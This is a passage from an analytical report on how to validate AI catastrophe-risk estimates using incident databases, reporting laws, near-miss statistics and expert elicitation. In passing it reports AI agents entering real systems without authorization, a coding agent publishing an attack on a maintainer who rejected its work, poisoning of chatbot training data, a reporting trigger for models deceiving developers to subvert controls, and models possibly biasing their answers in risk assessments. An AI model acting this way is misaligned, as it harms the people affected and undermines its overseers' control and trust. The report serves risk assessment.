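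The database had added 108 entries between November and January and 109 between February and April, so the latest figure looks like a jump of about a third. Atherton warned against reading it that way. After noticing manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he had searched the local press and worked back through older cases, which added a cluster of Kosovo entries. Some events in the batch date from 2021 or earlier. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, found that incident reports in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Those counts are also an unreliable measure of the trend. Our World in Data, which charts them in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, notes that they probably understate the true number and that figures for past years change.

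The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find and label news stories. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,935 two months later. The total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, partly because the OECD also counts "hazards", situations that could plausibly lead to harm. In November these included a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. A bank would not call either a near miss, since nothing had started to go wrong. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both the total and the share depend on how much journalists write about AI.

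A third project, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, uses language models to classify records from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Agreement between the two therefore doesn't confirm either. In an earlier edition, only 2% of the reported incidents had happened before deployment, so the record contains very little of what developers see in their own tests.

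The number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often a use goes wrong, and how likely somebody is to notice and publish the failure. If use doubles and the chance of publication rises by half, reports triple even though AI is no more dangerous per use. A validator needs to separate use from publicity, because use affects the invented claim about one developer's total risk in a year.

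### What the law makes developers report

Legislators can require developers to disclose incidents that newspapers miss. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. This deadline doesn't shorten the delay before discovery, which accounts for most of the lag in banking. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties, including incident reporting. New York has also passed a reporting requirement in the RAISE Act.

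Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the California and EU rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. They write that under California's SB 53, the theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as an incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is an AI model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. The EU's categories all require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights.

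As of April 2026, no binding AI framework required developers to report near misses. By contrast, international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. ORX's reporting threshold of €20,000 is tens of thousands of times lower than the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A pool that recorded only losses above $1 billion would stay empty until the first catastrophe.

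Gomez and colleagues also built a filter of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the event, and later ones cover severity, spread across borders, and whether the case was a near miss. The filter escalated five incidents, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign, marked two as alerts, and discarded three.

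One of the discarded cases bears closely on the invented claim. Indian police had broken up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. The filter dropped the case at its first step. That may well have been correct, but it shows how the most relevant type of near miss can go unrecorded, because AI's role is hard to establish when police interrupt a plot early.

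The filter also grouped incidents with a common cause, which the authors say SB 53 does not provide for. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but the filter treated them as one case and escalated it. That decision depended heavily on judgement, because the case did not reach "severe" in any single category on the quantified scale they used. Ten incidents that the authors chose themselves cannot show how often such a filter would miss something. The authors also acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

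Developers can also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This may help members fix weaknesses, but outside validators cannot use it to count incidents and near misses unless the Forum publishes totals.

### Agents that got into real systems

In 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without authorization. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models were involved in similar cases. For a risk estimate, these are near misses because the AI systems did something that could form part of a catastrophe, but nobody has reported harm on the scale of the SB 53 threshold.

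Public records capture such cases slowly and unevenly. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated November 10 about an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian health department's website the previous June. By then the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced an AI safety regulator that would require rapid reporting of incidents. On March 18 an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees not supposed to see it. The AI Incident Database did not add the case until May or later. Atherton left several agent cases from late July for the next roundup because he processed them after his cutoff.

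It matters who discovers an incident. Anthropic detected and disrupted the state-sponsored campaign, whose operators had used its coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. But outside security researchers found that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had left a database exposed. In another of the ten cases, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or the AI model behind it. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most types of incident at the earliest stage but have the least incentive to report them.

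If two groups look for incidents independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose a developer finds 20 unauthorized entries by its agents and outside researchers find 10, of which 5 are also on the developer's list. The developer caught half of the entries the researchers found. If it catches half of all entries, the true total is about 40, and neither group found about 15 of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both groups find conspicuous incidents more easily, which seems likely here. The calculation is possible only if the record includes who found each incident.

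A common record would also need details that ORX already requires in some form, such as the date of each event and a single rule for what counts as one event. It would need the AI model's version, the safeguards that failed, the safeguard that finally held, and the amount of use during the period. It would have to include incidents in testing as well as those after release, because an agent under test can also enter a real system.

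Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in banking. A large fraud in Western Europe could have happened at any of dozens of the 79 banks, but with ten developers, almost any useful description of an incident would reveal which one was involved. Under the 2011 standards, the accounting firm PwC contacted members when ORX had questions about their reported losses. An AI pool could give developers' names to a similar intermediary, or to a regulator, and let other developers and validators see only the causes and totals.

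### From near misses to a probability

Nuclear regulators have a method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe from near misses. It starts from an event tree, a diagram that begins with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

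Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The other works, and nothing else happens. The analyst treats the two failures as certain, since they occurred, and uses the tree to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. The Commission calls an event an accident precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million.

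Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated rate of core damage. If three precursors in 500 reactor-years had conditional probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, the sum would be 0.0016 and the rate about 3 in a million per reactor-year. Using only the fact that no core damage occurred in those 500 reactor-years would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% per reactor-year, roughly 2,000 times as high. The precursor estimate is lower because it uses the tree's probabilities for failures that have not happened.

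The invented claim, with its 2 serious attempts a year and four steps, has a similar structure. If the other nine developers face the same conditions, the claim implies these totals over 30 developer-years:

| Stage | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 60 |
| Past the first step | 30 |
| Past the second step | 3 |
| Past the third step | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe | 0.03 |

Catastrophes are too rare to test the claim, but attempts that get past the second step are common enough. Suppose the pooled record contained 12 of them instead of the expected 3. If the claim were right and the attempts independent, the chance of seeing 12 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. A validator could then reject the developer's numbers before any catastrophe had happened. If the last two steps do have probabilities of 0.1 each, each of the 12 attempts had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe.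 The estimated rate of catastrophe would then be 12 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or 0.004 a year, four times the published figure.

Nobody can do this with real data yet, because there is no reliable count of attempts or of the amount of use during which they occurred. A nuclear regulator knows how many reactors ran and for how long, but AI developers hold most of the corresponding figures privately. Attempts may also go undetected. If the industry notices only one in four attempts that pass the second step, 12 real cases would appear as 3, and the record would seem to confirm the claim.

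The other is the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Engineers can test a backup generator hundreds of times to find out how often it fails to start, but no one can run an attack to completion that many times. The last two factors of 0.1 therefore remain judgements, however many near misses the pool contains. They may also be too low for attackers capable enough to get that far. Jackson and colleagues add that the nuclear method assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system can fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. A catastrophe that followed a path missing from the tree would have no precursors in the record, because nobody would have known to look for them.

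### Ten developers with one flaw

The 9.5% bound from 30 clean developer-years assumes that the ten developers are independent, which would be false if they shared a weakness. Developers may train their AI models on much of the same material, use the same software, or copy each other's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues describe a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that set out to plant disinformation in AI training data. This one network reached ten major chatbots, which repeated its narratives 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a rater of news sources.

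In the extreme case, the only route to catastrophe is one flaw that all ten developers share. Each year, either something triggers the flaw and all ten have a catastrophe, or nothing does and none has one. Ten clean records in one year then provide the same information as one, so three years of them count as three developer-years rather than 30. The bound therefore rises from 9.5% to 63%, the same as for one developer's three years alone, although the records have not changed.

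Each developer's risk is probably partly shared with the others and partly its own. Suppose half of its yearly risk comes from shared flaws and half from private causes. The chance of a clean record is the chance that no shared flaw caused a catastrophe in three years, multiplied by the chance that no private cause did in 30 developer-years. The 95% upper bound on each developer's yearly risk is then about 17%. If shared flaws account for 90% of the risk, the bound is about 46%. If all the risk is shared and the hazard has doubled every year, the three years are equivalent to only 1.26 years at today's rate, and the bound is 91%.

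Banking offers only limited guidance on how large the shared portion is. Cope and Antonini, in *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database*, found little evidence of strong correlation between ORX losses, and slight evidence that very bad quarters coincide, but they compared categories of loss, not banks. The years before the 2008 financial crisis are less reassuring. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the later spike in losses largely to improper practices at large banks, such as mis-selling mortgage-backed securities. The banks recognised these losses in their accounts only years afterwards, so their earlier records did not show them, even though several banks already shared the same cause.

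The same dependence affects near misses. If 12 attempts got past the second step because of one weakness in a safeguard that every developer had copied, they would probably count as one event under ORX's rule for losses within a bank. That would be too generous to the developer, since 12 attackers did get through, but treating them as 12 independent tests of the claim would also be wrong. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) include a shared list of causes and a label for industry loss events. An AI pool would need both from the start, because a validator cannot choose between 9.5% and 63% without knowing which incidents have a common cause.

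## Scenarios and probabilities drawn from experts

Even with a complete record of near misses, the last steps of the invented claim would still depend on someone's judgement. Banks face the same problem with severe losses that neither they nor their competitors have suffered. They use scenario elicitation, a structured procedure for getting scenarios and their probabilities from experts.

### How a bank workshop produces a number

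Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches, banks had to supplement their loss data with scenarios of rare, severe losses. A bank would typically bring together the managers who ran a business, specialists in its technology or legal risks, and a facilitator from the risk department. The facilitator gave the group records of past losses at the bank and at other banks. The group then chose a specific event, such as an employee helping an outsider to divert large payments, and estimated how often it would happen and how much it would cost.

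Suppose the managers say that the fraud would happen once in ten years, that a typical case would cost $5 million, and that one case in ten would cost more than $50 million. An analyst fits a curve to these answers. With a lognormal curve, a common choice because it allows a few very large losses, the bank should expect to lose more than about $330 million once in a thousand years. If the managers had said $30 million instead of $50 million, the figure would be about $130 million. The managers did not discuss a loss of either size, so a validator needs to examine the curve as closely as the answers.

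Validators first check the records of who took part, what evidence they saw and why they chose these numbers. They also compare the scenario with losses at other banks. If the fraud happened once in ten years at each bank, a pool of 79 banks should contain about eight cases a year. If it contains only one or two, the managers' estimate is probably too high, unless their bank is unusually large or exposed.

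Validators also look for known biases. People give too much weight to events they remember easily, such as last year's fraud at a rival, and stay close to the first number they hear. The ranges they give are usually too narrow. A manager whose unit must hold more capital if the estimate is high has a reason to keep it low. A facilitator can reduce some of these biases by collecting written answers before the discussion.

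A validator of AI risk estimates can check the documents and look for biases in the same way, but has no data on past AI catastrophes to compare the scenario with, so how the experts reached their answers matters even more.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI describe the fullest AI counterpart to the bank workshop in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their calculation has nearly the same form as the invented claim, but they estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, and they estimate the harm instead of fixing it at the SB 53 threshold.

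To build scenarios, analysts combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues mostly keep those that have been common in the past, discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and make sure to include cases in which AI is likely to help. They acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios, but argue that novel ones are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is weaker for catastrophes, because an event above the SB 53 threshold may well be of a kind that nobody has seen.

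For events that have no precedent, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that standing teams keep writing detailed scenarios of catastrophes nobody had previously imagined, and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and losses. The paper gives the example of an exercise in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program that asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread caesium-137 over Atlanta on a particular Tuesday at 11 a.m. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, so each insurer can work out which of its policies would pay.

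Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters who set the probabilities, whereas in a bank workshop the same managers often do both. Separating the roles is useful because a detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes that exact event less likely. The underwriters should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of events that the story represents.

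**Splitting the attack into steps.** Analysts work backwards from the harm and divide the attack into steps until an expert can estimate the chance that each one succeeds. Adding more steps can make the estimate worse. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers could get into a network can draw on many known break-ins, whatever route the attackers took. If the analysts divide entry into particular techniques, they will miss some routes, and the experts may picture different attacks for different parts. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid dividing a step when there are data on its outcome but little on how attackers achieve it.

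The analysts estimate a baseline for each quantity, which is its value in a world where attackers have no useful AI. They use historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. Banks or AI developers could use the same test, which takes little effort, to find out whether a reviewer would notice a mistake. But Murray and colleagues tested only one reviewer, with three errors, and a validator would also want to know how small an error he could catch.

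To connect the estimates with what AI models can do, the analysts choose benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI models) as indicators. They look for tasks that resemble the steps of the attack and can be ranked by difficulty, including some that the best AI models cannot yet solve.

The analysts then ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete a step with the help of an AI model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. The experts answer under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The group discusses the answers, each expert revises their own, and the analysts combine the revised versions.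 Because everyone writes down an estimate before the discussion, the first person to speak has less influence than in an ordinary meeting.

The invented claim shows how much small changes at this stage can matter. Suppose that the developer took 0.1 for each of the last three steps from attacks without AI, and the experts decide that the AI model's help would double each of them. The estimate becomes:

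2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If the experts had given each of the three steps a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the estimate would have been 1 in 125 a year, eight times the published figure. No single change would have looked dramatic, so a reviewer who checked the steps one at a time might accept them all without noticing their combined effect.

To save effort, Murray and colleagues do not ask how AI affects steps in their cyber scenarios that already succeed at least 85% of the time. AI can raise the success rate of each of these steps by at most 18%. Three of them together could still raise the overall estimate by up to 63%, so a validator should check how many there are.

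The analysts turn each expert's answers into a curve. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities without a fixed upper limit they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its average is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert's curve for serious attempts runs from 1 to 9 a year and peaks at 2, its average is 3. The peak matches the developer's figure of 2, but the expected number of catastrophes depends on the average, so using 3 would raise the claim from 0.001 to 0.0015.

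A computer then draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Each round uses only one expert's answers, which matters when some experts are consistently more worried than others. Suppose one expert puts each of the last three steps at 0.2 and another puts each at 0.05. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of about 0.004 catastrophes a year. Picking an expert at random for each step would give about 0.002, because most rounds would mix high answers with low ones.

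The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm. It does not show how bad a very bad year would be, which a bank needs to know to estimate its thousand-year loss. Murray and colleagues say their method probably understates the risk when a few extreme events dominate, and recommend modelling such events separately. An expected loss of $10 million a year could come from losses of $10 million every year or from a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, and only the cyberattack would be near the SB 53 threshold.

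### Nine cyber scenarios

Much the same team applied the method to cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by the most capable states. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

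Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. They then revised their estimates after an online discussion led by superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The process took weeks or months, and the team used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios.

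In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk models gave higher expected losses when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than in a world without useful AI. Expected losses were higher still with an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The AI available at the time raised expected losses most for phishing by amateurs, because it could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from better chances of success or greater damage in others. The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

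The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities was greater when the hypothetical AI was more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert gave an estimate one-third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. A validator could find both oddities by reading the answers.

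The team also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts and averaged 0.38, so some adjusted their ranges much more sensibly than others. But an expert who is far from the average isn't necessarily wrong, and all nine could have been wrong together.

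These risk models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders do not respond. In the invented claim, however, the 0.5 probability for the first step accounts for limited access.

### Language models as stand-in experts

For the simulated panel, the team asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked that its estimates were plausible. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors widened this gap, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

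In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated panel's estimates implied that the AI of the time reduced the risk. The language model's reasons were mostly that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction may have come from the shape of the ranges. The simulated ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and cutting off the upper end of a range lowers its average. For example, a PERT curve from 1 to 9 that peaks at 2 has an average of 3, while a curve from 1 to 3 with the same peak has an average of 2.

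Some simulated estimates were also inconsistent with the question. An AI model that could solve a harder task sometimes received a lower estimate than one that could solve only an easier task, although the first could do everything the second could. In another check, Murray and colleagues described the same AI models to the estimator by their scores on two benchmarks and got estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but they could all still be too low.

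Jackson and colleagues call using AI to estimate the dangers of AI circular, because the estimators are the same kind of system as the ones under assessment. They warn that more capable AI models might recognise that they were in a risk assessment and give biased answers. They do not rule out simulated experts, since human ones are scarce and expensive, but they want them to work under human oversight. If the developer in the invented example got its three figures of 0.1 from its own AI model, no independent party would have estimated them.

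### Weighting experts by their record

In their simulations, Murray and colleagues gave every human expert equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge their own uncertainty accurately. Analysts ask the experts test questions to which only the analysts know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The analysts then check how often the true answers fall below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, and above it.

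With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer below the range, nine in each of its two parts, and one above. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, so an expert with exactly this result scores 1. If three answers fall below the range, seven in each part and three above, the score is about 0.1. If five fall in each of these four places, it is about 0.0001.

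Cooke's method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that an expert can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Analysts can also give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a set minimum.

Suppose the expert who scored 1 puts the last step of the invented claim at 0.3, and the expert who scored 0.1 puts it at 0.1. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 90% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.28, compared with 0.2 under equal weights. The claim would rise to 0.0028 instead of 0.002.

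Suitable test questions are hard to find. Analysts could ask cybersecurity experts about ransomware rates in countries they don't know well, or about the results of unpublished trials. Good answers would show that an expert's ranges reflect their uncertainty, but not that the expert understands an attack that has never happened. For the last step of the claim, the method relies on the hope that experts who are realistic about their ignorance on ordinary questions will be realistic about it here too.

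### Forecasts of epidemics and extinction

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the estimates were for 2028, and participants also estimated the risk if language models had certain capabilities or if particular safeguards were in place.

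The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Leading AI models have since outscored expert virologists on a test of this kind, though the evidence on whether they can solve problems in a real laboratory is mixed. At least part of the condition for the 1.5% estimate may therefore already be met.

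A validator could use this result as a benchmark for the invented claim. The experts' figures imply that AI would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly worldwide risk of a large epidemic. If ten developers shared this equally, each would account for 0.12%, above the developer's 0.1%. The claim also covers cyberattacks and harms as small as 51 deaths, so its probability should be higher than the figure for large epidemics alone. Developers do not contribute equally and the experts may be wrong, so the comparison does not refute the claim, but the developer would have to explain why its estimate is lower.

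The institute could not check the 1.5% against events, but it could test forecasts on a related question. The organisation Active Site had run a randomised controlled trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the institute reported that superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw one another's forecasts.

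The second test covered a much wider set of risks. From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast events over the next few years as well as long-run threats such as human extinction, and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Although the tournament rewarded good arguments, neither group changed the other's mind much in four months.

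By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. These 38 covered topics including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the short-term forecasts and found that superforecasters and specialists had performed about equally well overall. These scores therefore give no reason to prefer the more pessimistic group's view of extinction over the other's.

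### From accurate forecasts to unprecedented events

Even if one group had scored better, it would not be obvious how much more to trust its forecasts of catastrophes. Accurate forecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, change their minds when new evidence arrives, and avoid claiming certainty. These habits should help with any question, and someone who lacks them on short-term questions is unlikely to have them when thinking about extinction, so a poor score is a good reason to distrust a forecaster.

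A good score is less informative, because it mostly reflects forecasts of events that are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. A few dozen answered questions cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, and neither can 30 clean developer-years. If 38 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 68% chance that none will, and a forecaster who gave each of them 0.1% would then get a nearly perfect score. Questions about AI are also often not independent, because one unexpectedly good AI model can change the answers to many of them.

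Short-term questions also usually have past figures to extrapolate from. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores or solar capacity from recent data, but there is no such data for a new kind of attack. The forecaster has to decide which known events it resembles, and two people with equally good records may choose different ones. They could disagree for years, as forecasters did throughout the four-month tournament, without either making a mistake that would show up in their scores.

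Forecasters said that if a future laboratory trial found that language models improved laboratory success fivefold, they would expect the chance of a large outbreak to double. The trial can test the fivefold improvement, but whether the risk would then double also depends on how many people would try to cause an outbreak, what else would stop them and how far the disease would spread, which a trial cannot measure. An accurate forecast of the trial's result is evidence that the forecaster understands the part of the risk that the trial measures.

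For the invented claim, a validator could therefore have more confidence in expert estimates of the early steps, such as obtaining the AI model's help, because tests and records can show which experts predict them well. The validator should have the least confidence in estimates of the final step, from a nearly complete attack to harm on the scale described in SB 53, because no forecaster has a record of predicting anything similar.

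### Substitutes for back-testing

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build and check AI risk models. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. They could not agree on a standard for risk models that cannot be tested against outcomes, but they identified several partial checks.

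One is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the inputs as bank validators do. If the result barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. Here is what this might look like for the invented claim, with invented ranges and only one factor changed at a time:

| Factor | Developer's figure | Plausible range | Resulting yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
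| First step | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 |
| Second step | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
| Third step | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Fourth step | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The fourth step matters most because the experts know least about it. The first step is probably the easiest to study, but more research on it would hardly change the result. The table cannot show what happens if several factors are wrong together, or if the most likely attack follows a route that is not in the risk model. A developer has to add a margin for those possibilities.

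The participants also suggested checking whether different sets of estimates rank the factors in the same order of importance. Analysts can do this with Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the factors that caused it. When factors are multiplied, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of how many times larger it became. If AI tripled the number of attempts and doubled each of the last three steps, the estimate would rise 24-fold. Attempts would account for 35% of the increase and each step for 22%.

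If a second panel gave quite different numbers but also ranked attempts first, the developer would have more reason to focus on reducing attempts, even without knowing the true size of the risk. If the second panel ranked attempts last, the risk model would be a poor guide to what to fix. Jackson and colleagues caution that a stable ranking shows only that the risk model is coherent.

Partial validation tests one part of a risk model against reality. The most promising tests are uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model's help and another attempts it without. Suppose an expert panel thinks that AI doubles the chance of completing the second step of the claim from 10% to 20%. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. This is expensive but possible for a task that is safe to give to volunteers. Murray and colleagues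 intend to register their predictions before such trials, so that nobody can adjust the risk model afterwards to fit the result.

Researchers running trials can recruit novices but not a state's best hackers, and they can study only the AI models that exist at the time. Some predictions can instead be checked against real crime. One of the cyber risk models implies that ransomware attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data will rise substantially once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. If it did not appear, that would count against the risk model. However, AI and crime are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to tell what had caused any change.

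Finally, the participants suggested keeping a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them and how confident the analysts are. They generally thought that analysts should review a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, without waiting for a fixed date. This is very important because AI is improving so quickly. In the cyber study's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved about 60%.

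For the invented claim, the entry for the third step might record that the estimate of 0.1 assumes attackers still need a skilled person to correct the AI model's mistakes. It would list the tests that support this assumption and the result that would show it no longer holds. If a new AI model produced that result, the developer would have to withdraw the 1-in-1,000 figure until experts had estimated the step again.

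## When the danger comes from someone who adapts

A risk estimate can go out of date because somebody reacts to it or to the safeguards it prompts. A burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try a window, whereas raising a dam does not send a flood to the next valley. The chance that a burglar uses the front door therefore depends partly on how the householder secures it, and the record of past burglaries shows only what burglars chose before the lock was fitted.

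The invented claim treats attackers more like floods, because it assumes that the number of attempts and their chances of success stay the same whatever the developer does next.

### Fraud, trading limits and shared risk models

Banks have long dealt with opponents who adapt. After British banks introduced chip and PIN cards in the mid-2000s, forged cards became less useful in shops, and criminals turned to using stolen card numbers to buy things by phone and internet. A risk model built on earlier losses could have predicted the savings in shops but not the new losses elsewhere. Ransomware gangs have adapted too. Companies with good backups could recover their files without paying, so gangs began to steal the files as well and threaten to publish them.

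People inside a bank adapt too. Many trading desks work under a limit on value-at-risk, the loss they should exceed on only one day in a hundred, which supervisors back-test. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash, and the position earns $100,000 on an ordinary day and loses $150 million on one day in a thousand. It loses about $50,000 a day on average, but the crash is too rare to affect value-at-risk, so the position uses none of the trader's limit. Back-testing would not catch it quickly, because 78% of years would have no crash and nearly all the others would have a single breach, which supervisors consider unremarkable.

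The Basel Committee later based capital requirements for trading on expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which for this position is about $5.9 million. That closes this gap, but traders can look for ways around the new measure too. They may also be able to change the risk model. In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase that had breached its value-at-risk limit adopted a new model that roughly halved the reported figure. The unit's portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

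The economist Jon Danielsson made a more general argument in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002). Banks' risk models treat market prices as if they were natural phenomena, but prices depend on the actions of traders who use those models. Suppose ten banks hold the same bonds and rely on the same risk model. When prices swing more widely, the measured risk rises at all ten, and all ten sell to get back under their limits. Their sales push prices down, which raises the measured risk again. Each bank's calculation might have been reasonable if that bank had been the only one selling. Danielsson concluded that a risk model breaks down once it is used for regulation.

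Something similar could happen if ten AI developers relied on one test. Any flaw in the test would affect all of them, and each would have a reason to raise its models' scores, whether or not the risk fell.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Analysts of terrorism have argued about this problem more directly than bankers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic methods that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Its formula was:

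risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of a successful attack

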